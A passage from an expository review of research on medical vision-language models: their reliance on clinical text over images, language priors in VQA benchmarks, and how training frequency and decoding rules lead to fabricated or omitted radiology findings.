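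Reliance on text alone doesn't explain some of the results. A model that only ignored the photographs should have matched the 0.814 of the model trained on notes, but the joint model scored 0.716. Its very low final loss suggests that it also memorised many of the 7,000 training patients. On the chest X-rays, the joint model's image pathway had an AUC of 0.33 on its own, which is worse than guessing. This figure is a poor measure of how much the pathway had learned, because joint training optimised only the combined prediction and did not fix whether a higher image score meant disease or its absence. Removing an input at test time gives better evidence.

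### When the question predicts the answer

In medical VQA, a model can sometimes answer correctly from the question alone. A model that has learned SLAKE's 59-to-1 ratio of yes to no can answer the question about abnormalities without the image and still score well on the standard test set. Ye and colleagues therefore re-split SLAKE and VQA-RAD (which they call RadVQA) into SLAKE-CP and RadVQA-CP, in which the usual answer to a question differs between the training and test sets.

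The procedure first groups examples that have the same question and answer. It puts one group into the test set, then adds to the training set the group that best covers the words now in the test set, and repeats until the test set is large enough. All examples that pair "Does the rectum appear in the image?" with "yes" therefore end up in the same set. Among SLAKE questions that begin with "Which", the most common answer is "liver" in training and "lung" in testing. A model that answers from the question alone will tend to be wrong on this test set.

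The table gives the accuracy of a conventional model, without Ye and colleagues' correction for bias.

| Type of question | SLAKE | SLAKE-CP | RadVQA | RadVQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.851 | 0.337 | 0.563 | 0.735 |
| Plane of the scan | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.556 |
| Position | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.143 | 0.357 |
| Organ | 0.912 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Imaging method | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.606 | 0.250 |
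| Abnormality | 0.813 | 0.459 | 0.463 | 0.806 |

The drop on SLAKE is expected of a model that relies on the question. The model answered no questions about the plane of the scan correctly, which is worse than guessing, so it was probably repeating the answers paired with those questions in training. But the test can also penalize models that do use the image. If "coronal" was never the answer to a particular question in training, a model may not give that answer even when it has represented the plane correctly.

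RadVQA changes in the opposite direction, and Ye and colleagues do not explain why. The re-split changes the test questions as well as the answer frequencies, so RadVQA-CP may have an easier mix, with more yes-or-no questions. The re-split also has less effect on a dataset whose questions rarely repeat word for word, because most groups then contain a single example, whereas SLAKE's templates make repetition common. Chance may matter too, since VQA-RAD is small and scores of exactly 0.500 and 0.250 may come from a handful of questions.

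The imaging-method score falls from 0.606 to 0.250 on RadVQA-CP even though the overall score rises, so the model may still rely on the text of imaging-method questions. Because of these confounds, the drop from 0.851 to 0.337 is good evidence of a language prior in SLAKE but does not measure its size. Scoring a question-only model on each of the four test sets would show how much the re-split changed the prior.

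### Swapping one patient's text for another's

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (May 2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt contains clinical text that contradicts the film. They gave eight models 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR and asked whether each film was normal or abnormal. Half the cases had the label "No Finding", and the other half had exactly one of five conditions: atelectasis, an enlarged heart, consolidation, edema or pleural effusion.

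Each case came with a film and a text. In separate conditions, the team replaced either the text or the film with one from a patient with the opposite label and left the other input unchanged. They also ran the models with only one input. The table shows the accuracy of four models.

| Model | Matching film and text | Text swapped | Film swapped | Text only | Film only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
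| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

GPT-5's scores of 0.18 with swapped text and 0.82 with swapped films both show that it followed the text in about 82% of conflicts, so the higher score is not evidence of robustness. Both swaps make the film and text disagree, and only the scoring differs. Restrepo and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the input they had not swapped, which was the film when they swapped the text and the text when they swapped the film.

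The text-only score predicts these results almost exactly. A model that gets 83% of cases right from the text and never uses the film would score 0.83 with matching inputs or with the film swapped, and 0.17 with the text swapped. GPT-5 was within 0.01 of each figure. Yet without text it was still right on 67% of films, so it could extract some information from them.

Medical training did not remove the reliance on text. The score of MedGemma, Google's medical model, fell from 0.76 to 0.28 when the text was swapped, but only to 0.72 when the image was swapped. It scored higher with text alone (0.81) than with both inputs. Telling the models to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference.

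The paper also reports the share of correct answers that became wrong, but these figures don't fit its own formula, so the accuracies are safer to use. If GPT-5 was right on 83% of cases before the text swap and 18% after, at least 78% of its correct answers must have become wrong, but the paper gives 61.9%.

How serious a failure the experiment shows depends on what the text was, which the methods section describes inconsistently. It calls the text a report of "radiological findings and clinical interpretation" in one place and the clinical indication or history later. A report is the radiologist's account of the film, while an indication is what the referring doctor writes before the examination, such as "shortness of breath".

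The labels follow the CheXpert scheme, so they came from radiology reports. If the models received those reports, they had the text from which the correct answers were derived. The text-only score would then measure how well a model reads a report, and it would be unsurprising that the film added nothing. The swap would resemble a filing error that attaches one patient's finished report to another patient's film. That error is dangerous, but when a hospital wants a model to read a new film, there is no finished report yet.

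An earlier study by the same team makes this the more likely interpretation. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of swap on six open models and state that they put the radiology reports into the prompt after removing uncertain labels. An accuracy of 0.83 also seems too high for an indication alone. But it is somewhat low for a complete report, so the 2026 text may have been incomplete, or the models may have called a film abnormal because of a finding outside the five conditions. The 2025 study found the same pattern on 2,000 retinal scans with clinical notes. Swapping the notes reduced performance far more than swapping the scans, so the effect is not confined to radiology reports, although notes about glaucoma can also contain the diagnosis.

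Restrepo and colleagues' 2026 experiment with irrelevant history is closer to hospital software pulling old records into a prompt. They had GPT-5 write five earlier reports: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a chest X-ray. If the current film was normal, all five reports were abnormal, and vice versa. The team then included up to five of them in the prompt with the current film and its text.

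| Model | No earlier reports | Five earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The paper concludes that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative. This fits LLaVA 1.5 much better than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. One of the "irrelevant" reports was for an earlier chest X-ray, which a radiologist would want to see, although it should not determine how the new film is read. The strongest models' stability isn't evidence that they used the film, because the prompt still contained the current text and they may have been better at identifying which text to follow.

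### Weak image reading or too much weight on text

A model might follow the text because it reads images badly, in which case relying on text could be sensible. The benchmark *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) offers evidence on both explanations. It contains 452 difficult cases from published case reports, with an average of more than eight images each, including scans, microscope slides and laboratory results. Models chose the final diagnosis from several options.

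The team changed the 398 English cases in three ways. They removed the patient's history and physical examination, replaced that text with random tokens of the same length, or kept it and replaced the images with experts' written findings. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for three models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Images and history | History removed | Random text | Written findings and history |
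|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 38.69 | 42.21 | 39.70 | 52.26 |
| Lingshu | 36.93 | 43.97 | 41.71 | 54.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.92 | 34.42 | 34.67 | 50.50 |

Lingshu got about 28 more cases right without the history. Qwen2.5-VL got two more, which could easily be chance. For Lingshu, at least, the history seems to have drawn the model away from better evidence in the images. Its internal attention is consistent with this, since the gap between attention to text and to images narrowed when random tokens replaced the history.

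The design of the questions may exaggerate this benefit. Chen and colleagues took the wrong options from diagnoses that GPT-5 had listed as plausible for the case, and clinicians checked that the evidence ruled each one out. A patient's history often fits several plausible diagnoses, so it would help little in choosing among these options. The history would be much more useful to a doctor who did not yet have a list of possible diagnoses.

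Written findings helped far more than removing the history did. GPT-5.2's score rose from 60.45% to 75.13% when the findings replaced the images, so the problem was not limited to small models. However, part of the gain comes from having an expert interpret the image first, because experts' findings contain judgment as well as description.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each type of evidence affected the answer. For example, they removed the microscope slides and calculated how much the model's probabilities for the possible diagnoses changed, then did the same with the written findings from those slides. Removing the slides usually changed the probabilities less than removing the written findings. They describe this as underweighting visual evidence, but removing a slide would also have little effect on a model that can't interpret it.

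*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, August 2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, separates these explanations better because it starts from cases that a model has already answered correctly from the image alone. Its 2,522 test items, built from 240 cases, change the surrounding context while keeping the X-ray and the target finding fixed. Misleading text turned 45.6% to 78.1% of the correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the kind of text. Misleading visual context, such as an earlier X-ray, did so in 35.7% to 61.7% of cases.

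After misleading text, 74.6% of the changed answers matched the false label that the text suggested, compared with 17.6% after misleading visual context. Misleading text therefore usually led the models to the specific error it suggested, while an extra image often changed their answers without leading them to a particular error. Some of the original correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn, but that doesn't explain why text produced the suggested error so much more often.

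*When Prompts Mislead* (2026) makes the visual evidence easy to find by outlining a lesion on a photograph of the retina, then adds a sentence that names the wrong type of lesion. It measures text dominance as the drop in accuracy when the false sentence is added to the outlined image. This measure can mislead when comparing models, because a model with poor accuracy on the outlined image alone has less accuracy to lose.

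### When the mention of a scan changes the diagnosis

Text can change an answer even when it contains no medical evidence. In *Prompts Without Evidence* (March 2026), Vu and Balloccu tested twelve open-weight VLMs on two groups of research volunteers. The models had to distinguish 701 people with active major depression from 1,071 controls in a German cohort, and 487 people with cognitive decline from 849 without it in an American cohort.

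Brain MRI is weak evidence for the depression task. An earlier study searched about four million machine-learning models on the same German cohort, using brain scans along with genetic and environmental risk factors, and none exceeded 62% accuracy. A large improvement after adding an MRI is therefore suspicious.

Vu and Balloccu began with a written summary of each person's clinical data. They then added a passage saying that MRI data were available, without supplying any. In other conditions, they added a picture of the brain scan and measurements of brain regions, or replaced the picture with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a dog. The table shows two small models' F1 scores for depression.

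| Text added to the clinical summary | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| MRI data are available | 0.728 | 0.480 |
| Functional MRI data are available (false) | 0.702 | 0.361 |
| A passage about the weather | 0.056 | 0.031 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.723 when given the scan image and measurements, no better than when the scan was only mentioned. Adding unrelated text, a passage about weather, did not have the same effect as mentioning the scan. Across the twelve models, replacing the scan with an unrelated image did not consistently lower performance.

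Much of the gain came from a general shift towards "depressed". Mentioning MRI raised the average probability of depression for healthy controls as well as for patients. Such a shift raises F1 when a model initially gives almost no positive answers. Calling everyone depressed would score about 0.57 on this cohort, far above Qwen2.5-VL-3B's starting score of 0.153. The model reached 0.728, so it must also have used some of the clinical data to distinguish patients from controls, but those data were already in the prompt before MRI was mentioned.

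The effect varied by model and task. Larger models changed little on the depression task. On the cognitive-decline task, several models that had already done well from the clinical summary did worse when given the MRI passage.

A mention of missing data can also produce fabricated evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-3B often justified its answers with features of the brain scan, and a clinical psychologist who rated 48 of its explanations found unverifiable clinical details both with and without the scan. The average faithfulness score was below 3 out of 4 in every group, on a scale starting at 1. Explanations written with the scan and measurements scored higher than those written from the clinical summary alone, which is a small reason not to treat a plausible explanation as evidence that a model used the image. The study had only one rater and one model, so it can't support much broader conclusions.

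Vu and Balloccu tried to correct the behaviour with preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce preferred responses and less likely to produce rejected ones. They built 17,202 pairs from the cognitive-decline data. The preferred response in each pair was a correct answer written in response to a prompt that did not mention MRI. The rejected response was an answer that referred to brain imaging. They then tested the trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the depression data.

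| Input | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 0.153 | 0.459 |
| Summary and mention of MRI | 0.728 | 0.496 |
| Summary, mention, scan picture and measurements | 0.723 | 0.477 |

The model stopped referring to MRI, but its scores were between the 0.40 expected from random guessing and the 0.57 from calling everyone depressed. The rule for choosing rejected responses is probably part of the problem. It penalised references to brain imaging even when the model had received a real scan, so it taught the model to avoid the topic rather than check whether a scan was present. Vu and Balloccu suggest that the training may have disrupted whatever had produced the earlier gain or only removed words the model was using as a helpful signal, but their experiment can't distinguish the two.

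### When following the text is an error

Radiologists use clinical context when they read films, so a model that uses clinical text isn't necessarily wrong to do so. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) found that three medical models, CheXagent-3B, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, wrote better reports when they also received the indication, the imaging technique, earlier studies and additional views. Some of that gain may come from the extra images, and some from repeating context that also appears in the radiologist's reference report, which would raise the score without improving the model's image interpretation.

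The odds form of Bayes' rule also shows when a model should favour the text over the image. If the text and the film are independent sources of evidence about the disease, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each. GPT-5's scores in the swap experiment give a rough illustration. Assuming equal accuracy on normal and abnormal cases, an accuracy of 0.83 from text corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5, and 0.67 from the film to about 2. When the two disagree and the prior odds are even, the odds favour the text by about 2.4 to 1. Based on those two averages alone, the best policy is to follow the text every time. Restrepo and colleagues made the text wrong in every conflict, so this policy failed on almost every case where GPT-5 had interpreted the text correctly.

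But some films are more informative than others. A faint haze might change the odds by a factor of 2, while a large effusion might change them by a factor of 50 and should outweigh a note with a likelihood ratio of 5. GPT-5's results were so close to those of a text-only model that there is little sign that unambiguous films outweighed the notes. This similarity is a better reason for concern than the fall to 0.18 by itself.

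A model is plainly wrong to follow text that concerns another patient or has no bearing on the question, such as text about a wrist ultrasound. It is also wrong to change a diagnosis because the prompt mentions a scan that nobody supplied, since the mention has a likelihood ratio of about 1. It is harder to say how much a model should rely on a preliminary reading of the same film. The reading may be very reliable, but it isn't independent of the film, and a model that repeats it can't catch a pneumothorax that a tired doctor has missed.

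Whether a model should use the patient's history also depends on the task. A model estimating the patient's risk should take a history of heart failure into account, because it makes an effusion more likely. But a sentence in a radiology report such as "there is a left pleural effusion" is a claim about what the film shows, and the history can't make it true if the film shows no effusion. When the film is unclear, the history can justify describing an effusion as possible or recommending another examination.

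Testing whether a model adds anything to the patient's history requires knowing what the history already predicted. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, use discharge summaries written before each film to estimate how likely each finding was. The most informative cases are those where the film contradicts this estimate, such as an effusion in a patient with no known reason to have one. Average accuracy can hide failures on these cases. According to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a model that relies on expectations attached to a finding's name can score as well as one that uses the film.

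## How often a finding appears in training data, and the errors that follow

The expectations attached to a finding's name come partly from how often that finding appears in the training reports. The resulting frequency bias towards common findings can arise in two steps. During training, the model gets few examples of rare findings and little reward for recognising them. When it writes a report, always picking the most likely word can then make it name the common finding every time, even if it gives that finding only a slightly higher probability.

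### From a low probability to no mention

Suppose that 30% of the training reports describe a pleural effusion and 2% describe a rib fracture. Then 10,000 reports contain about 3,000 effusions but only 200 fractures, and those fractures differ in age, angle and position. A model that ignores the film and predicts the average rate for every patient has an average loss of 0.61 for effusion and 0.10 for fracture, so learning to detect effusions perfectly would reduce the loss about six times as much as learning to detect fractures perfectly. On a single film, by the odds form of Bayes' rule, the evidence in the image must favour a fracture by more than 49 to 1 before its probability exceeds one half, compared with about 2.3 to 1 for an effusion.

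The second step can cause errors even in a model that has learned these probabilities correctly. Suppose a model is calibrated, so that a finding is present on 60% of the films where the model gives it a probability of 60%. If the model gives a common finding 60% on each of 100 films and always writes whichever is likelier, presence or absence, it reports the finding on all 100 and fabricates it on 40. If it gives a rare finding 30% on each of 100 films, it never reports the finding and omits it on the 30 films that show it. The model could instead sample, which means mentioning a finding at random with the probability the model gives it.

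| Finding | Rule | Reported | Fabricated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (60%) | Pick the likelier option | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Common (60%) | Sample | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Rare (30%) | Pick the likelier option | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Rare (30%) | Sample | 30 | 21 | 21 |

Sampling reproduces the true frequencies but makes 90 errors, while picking the likelier option makes 70. Picking the likelier option is therefore better if all errors are equally harmful, but its fabrications all involve the common finding and its omissions all involve the rare one. Reporting the rare finding on all 100 films would replace 30 omissions with 70 fabrications. That is worth doing if an omission is more than 2.3 times as harmful as a fabrication, which may well be true for a pneumothorax.

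Real reports are more complicated because the model predicts words rather than findings. Radiologists can describe a fracture in many ways, so its probability is split among the different wordings. A stock phrase such as "no acute process" could be the most likely continuation even if all the wordings that report the fracture have a combined probability above 50%.

### Clinical words that disappear

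In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (March 2026), Parikh, Feragen and colleagues tested the effect of the decoding rule, which determines how a model chooses each word. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 60,000 chest X-ray examples, half from women and half from men, and had it write reports for 2,000 other X-rays. They kept the model the same and changed only the decoding rule, from greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next word) to sampling with increasing randomness, controlled by a temperature setting.

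| Decoding | Different reports, as a share of all reports | Similarity to radiologists' reports (BERTScore) | Erased terms | New or reversed associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.3% | 0.78 | 32 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.3 | 36.3% | 0.76 | 17 | 57 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 97.05% | 0.73 | 4 | 78 |
| Nucleus sampling, temperature 1 | 100% | 0.69 | 3 | 134 |

With greedy decoding, the model produced roughly six different reports for 2,000 patients. Greedy decoding and beam search, which keeps several likely sequences and returns the best, used only 22 to 38 distinct terms, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary. They also got the best similarity scores, because a template for a normal film overlaps with many real reports. A developer who chose a decoding method by score would therefore choose one that drops nearly all specific language.

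In this table, a term counts as "erased" if radiologists use it much more for one sex and the model's reports lose that difference. Two examples are "mastectomy" and "AICD", an implanted defibrillator. Parikh and colleagues measured the difference as the logarithm of the ratio between a word's rates in women's and men's reports. The measure does not test whether any particular patient's film showed what the model's report left out, and no clinician checked the flagged words.

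Sampling restored the vocabulary but also introduced associations absent from the radiologists' reports. Radiologists used "pneumothorax" about equally for both sexes, but at a low temperature the model tied it strongly to men, so not every recovered word reflects a recovered finding. The size of the collapse also depends on the model. LLaVA-Rad wrote different reports for 45.7% of films of the same kind with greedy decoding and 91.05% with sampling, so the near-total collapse is probably partly due to how Parikh and colleagues trained their own model.

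### Fabricated and omitted findings in six models

A lost vocabulary suggests that reports omit rare findings, but counting the omissions requires comparing each report with the findings on its film. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, May 2026) did this for 856 frontal films from 220 MIMIC-CXR patients. It tested five models that write text (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL) and BiomedCLIP, which matches an image to a list of labels. For each film, each model described the findings, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding, and listed possible diagnoses. The 15,408 outputs were all generated at temperature zero, the setting that favours the most likely words.

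Software searched the outputs for 12 findings, allowed for negation, and compared the results with the CheXpert labels. The share of outputs containing a hallucination ranged from 61.9% for BiomedCLIP to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL, with GPT-5.1 at 71.1% and Gemini 3 Flash at 71.2%.

| Most often fabricated | Rate | Most often omitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 29.6% | Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 79.8% |
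| Pleural effusion | 28.2% | Fracture | 75.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 24.1% | Pneumothorax | 71.2% |

An enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widening of the central shadow formed by the heart and the structures around it. The three fabricated findings are the most common in the test films, with 232 to 275 cases each, while the three omitted findings have 18 to 30 each. This is the pattern expected from the decoding example.

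The yes-or-no questions show a different preference, for one answer over the other. The right answer was "yes" to 79% of these questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates, 20.8% and 20.9%, which are almost the same as that. Averaging the accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions gives LLaVA-NeXT 50.0% and Gemini 52.7%, about the same as guessing. Qwen2-VL favored "no" and detected only 20.8% of the findings that were present, so a single rate of over-reporting can't describe all of these models.

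Longer outputs also contained more errors. Outputs with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, while those without one averaged 402, and length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.782. Some of this difference comes from the prompts, since a request for possible diagnoses produces more text and more speculation. Among the short yes-or-no answers, length did not predict hallucination (AUC 0.449).

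Wang and Li claim that hallucinations are most severe on normal films. A second language model graded the severity of each hallucination, and it rated 51.9% of those on normal films as clinically dangerous, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal films. The results for individual models do not fit this claim well. Of the six models, only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest rate of severe errors on normal films, and two had their lowest rate there. The two sets of figures may differ because one counts individual hallucinations and the other counts whole outputs. Some of the difference between normal and abnormal films also follows from the definitions, because a normal film has no findings to omit and the grading scale uses a pneumothorax invented on a normal film as an example of the worst grade.

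Another problem is that the grader flagged hallucinations in 34 of the 38 outputs that human annotators had judged clean. The keyword search did much better, with an F1 score of 0.959, so the counts of fabricated and omitted findings are more trustworthy than the severity figures.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Wang and Li attribute the pattern to frequency bias learned in training, but they did not measure how often findings appear in the models' training data. The makers of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash do not publish that data. InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL are general-purpose models trained mostly on material other than the Boston radiology reports in MIMIC-CXR, and BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million image-text pairs from the scientific literature. A finding that is rare in MIMIC-CXR could be common in textbooks and teaching websites, which favour dramatic cases such as pneumothorax.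 Wang and Li also suggest that training data over-represent abnormal reports, whereas Parikh and colleagues say that normal films dominate the datasets.

The errors may instead depend on how visible a finding is, rather than how often it appears in training data. A fracture can be a hairline on one rib and a pneumothorax a faint edge near the top of the lung, while "lung opacity" covers almost any haze. Such a broad label is easy to report and, because many different phrases match it, easy to fabricate. Radiologists' reports left an enlarged cardiomediastinum uncertain on 40 of the test films and positive on only 30, so readers may disagree about that label however common it is.

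The omission rates for rare findings also come from very few patients. Only 18 films show a fracture, and asking six models three questions about the same films doesn't enlarge that sample. If each film counts as one independent case, the 95% interval around the 75.0% omission rate runs from roughly 50% to 90%.

An older model allows a better test because its training reports are known. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) trained a report generator called RadTex on MIMIC-CXR. For each finding, they measured precision, the share of RadTex's positive mentions that matched the radiologist's report. Precision was higher for findings that were more frequent in the training data (correlation 0.89). The correlation was 0.78 for R2Gen and 0.62 for M² Trans, two other report generators of the time. Quigley and colleagues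 suggested that more balanced training data could reduce hallucinations.

The same trend appears in a baseline that ignores the film and assigns each patient a random report from the training set. This is a serious objection because the precision of a random report equals the share of test films that have the finding, so common findings automatically score higher. Dividing the odds implied by RadTex's precision by the odds implied by the random report's precision removes this effect. The result is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a mention by RadTex should change a reader's estimate of the odds that the finding is present.

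| Finding | Share of training reports | Precision, random report | Precision, RadTex | Likelihood ratio of a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 38.2% | 0.346 | 0.543 | 2.2 |
| Enlarged heart | 29.2% | 0.276 | 0.369 | 1.5 |
| Pneumothorax | 23.6% | 0.022 | 0.154 | 8.1 |
| Consolidation | 10.1% | 0.089 | 0.151 | 1.8 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 9.5% | 0.088 | 0.086 | 1.0 |
| Fracture | 2.6% | 0.019 | 0.085 | 4.8 |

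By this measure, RadTex's mentions of fractures carried more information than its mentions of effusions. Pneumothorax appears in 23.6% of training reports but in about 2% of test films, so the second column almost certainly includes reports that mention a finding only to rule it out. Consolidation and an enlarged cardiomediastinum have nearly the same frequency, but a mention of an enlarged cardiomediastinum carried no information. This supports the view that some findings are hard to identify for reasons other than rarity.

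The effect of rarity is clearer in the findings that RadTex omitted. It reported 57.9% of effusions but only 6.9% of fractures. RadTex chose its words by sampling, so greedy decoding can't explain the omissions. Another experiment suggests that the encoder had represented some of the missing findings. Quigley and colleagues trained a classifier on the encoder's output and made RadTex write a sentence about every finding the classifier flagged. The share of pneumothoraces reported rose from 27.5% to 90.1%, while precision fell from 0.154 to 0.065. The share of fractures reported fell from 6.9% to 0.6%, presumably because the classifier covered only nine labels with more than 100 test examples each, and fractures would have been too rare to qualify.

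RadTex is small by later standards, and its scores reflect report generation as it was in 2023. Neither study ran a cleaner test of frequency, which would train the same model twice on the same films, with extra copies of the fracture reports in one run.

### Taking a vote among models

If models make different mistakes, a vote among them might remove some of those mistakes. Wang and Li tried this by reporting a finding only when a minimum number of the six models mentioned it.

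| Rule | Fabrication rate | Omission rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.439 |
| At least three | 0.054 | 0.530 | 0.518 |
| At least four | 0.008 | 0.727 | 0.413 |
| Votes weighted by calibration | 0.099 | 0.358 | 0.563 |
| Votes weighted by record on each finding | 0.050 | 0.519 | 0.534 |

The last rule cuts fabrication by 84.8%, the figure Wang and Li emphasise, compared with a rule that accepts whatever at least one of the six models mentions. That baseline fabricates at least as much as the worst of the six. A hospital would want to know how this voting rule compares with the best single model, but the paper does not give that comparison for individual findings.

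Voting has the same problem as the decoding example, because a rare finding that only two of six models detect fails a three-vote rule. The calibration-weighted vote gives more weight to models whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, so Gemini 3 Flash gets 39.5% of the vote and Qwen2-VL 6.2%. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained a hallucination. Even this rule, the best overall, misses more than a third of the findings. Wang and Li present the vote as a filter before a radiologist reads the film. The radiologist can still catch a missed finding if they don't assume that a finding the vote left out is absent.

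### Unusual anatomy

The effects of frequency and visibility are easier to separate when a person can easily see the unusual feature. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) introduced AdversarialAnatomyBench for this purpose. The benchmark has 100 images of rare anatomical variants and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, from seven kinds of imaging. Its 34 questions are simple, such as how many fingers are on the hand, how many kidneys there are, or on which side the tip of the heart lies. For each atypical image, the correct answer differs from the usual one.

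Across 25 VLMs, mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. Three medical students, in their third, fourth and sixth years, answered the same questions. The bias rate in the table is the share of atypical images for which the model gave the answer that would be right for typical anatomy.

| | Typical | Atypical | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
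| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

A rule that ignored the images and always gave the typical answer would score about 100% on the typical half and 0% on the atypical half, for an average of 50% across the two. The 25 models averaged 49.5%, GPT-5 61.9% and the students 87.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on the typical half but averaged only 57.5%. Much of its apparent skill at reading normal anatomy could therefore come from defaulting to the typical answer.

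The errors were usually toward typical anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models counted two in 96% of cases. They counted five fingers on 74% of hands that had more. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored 26 points higher than Gemma 3 on typical images and four points lower on atypical ones. Training on medical data may have taught it more about what bodies usually look like than about how to check what an image shows.

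Accuracy on atypical images barely rose with model size, from 25.0% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model (2 billion parameters) to 25.9% for the largest (235 billion), while accuracy on typical images rose from 71.0% to 78.0%. Giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet more time to reason changed their accuracy on atypical images by at most four points. Mayer and colleagues also warned eight models that the image might show rare or non-standard anatomy. Seven improved by 4 to 14 points, and GLM-4.5V got worse by 6. When the models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the atypical images.

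One prompt did reverse the gap. It contained a statement that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, the answer that atypical anatomy would imply, and an instruction to give a different answer only if the image directly supported it.

| Model | Atypical, usual prompt | Atypical, reversed | Typical, usual prompt | Typical, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
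| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

The rise on atypical images proves little, because the prompt contained the correct answer to those questions. The fall on typical images is more informative, because GPT-5's accuracy dropped by almost half when the prompt gave a wrong answer, even though the images showed ordinary anatomy. This is the same kind of text dominance that the swapped reports produced. It shows that a prior in the prompt can override the image, but not that a prior from the training data caused the original errors.

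Mayer and colleagues also had no counts of how often each finding appeared in the training data. They used rarity in the population as a stand-in (about 1 person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney), although medical websites collect such cases because they are unusual. Atypical anatomy may also be harder to see. The students scored eight points lower on it, and the image encoders of two open models often produced similar embeddings for typical and atypical images. But the average model lost 43 points, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

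The follow-up tests suggest that the models don't have one fixed preference for normality. When asked only whether anything in an image was atypical, most of the models answered yes for most images, including typical ones. Mayer and colleagues then used 70 images to ask for a clinical decision instead, such as whether one team was enough for a delivery that might involve twins or triplets. GPT-5 scored 88.6% on atypical anatomy and 22.9% on typical anatomy. The models tended to choose the cautious option, which was correct only when the anatomy was atypical.

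This helps reconcile the benchmark with *HalluCXR*, where models reported disease on normal films. A request to describe a hospital film is usually followed by a description of disease, and a question about the number of kidneys is usually followed by "two". The relevant prior depends on the question as well as the anatomy, so overall counts of how often a finding appears in training data would not capture it.

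### Findings that appear together

Frequency bias makes a model more likely to report a common finding on every film. Co-occurrence is a more specific form of this problem, in which the model is more likely to report the finding only when a feature that usually appears with it is present. That feature becomes a shortcut for the finding's label.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 films, 300 show an effusion. Atelectasis appears on 180 of those 300 and on 70 of the other 700. A model that recognises every effusion but can't detect atelectasis gives atelectasis a probability of 60% when there is an effusion and 10% when there isn't. If it writes the more likely option, it reports atelectasis on all 300 films with an effusion and on none of the other 700. It therefore fabricates the finding on 120 films and omits it on 70.

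The model reported atelectasis 300 times when the true number was 250, so a check on overall frequency would find only slight over-reporting and miss the fault. Giving rare findings more weight in training does not address the fault, since neither finding here is rare. Developers would have to weaken the link between the two findings, for instance by training on more films that show one without the other.

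Doctors have good reason to expect pleural effusion and atelectasis together, because fluid around a lung can compress it. But a radiologist who read some of the reports that RadTex generated pointed out sentences that connected conditions with no causal link between them.

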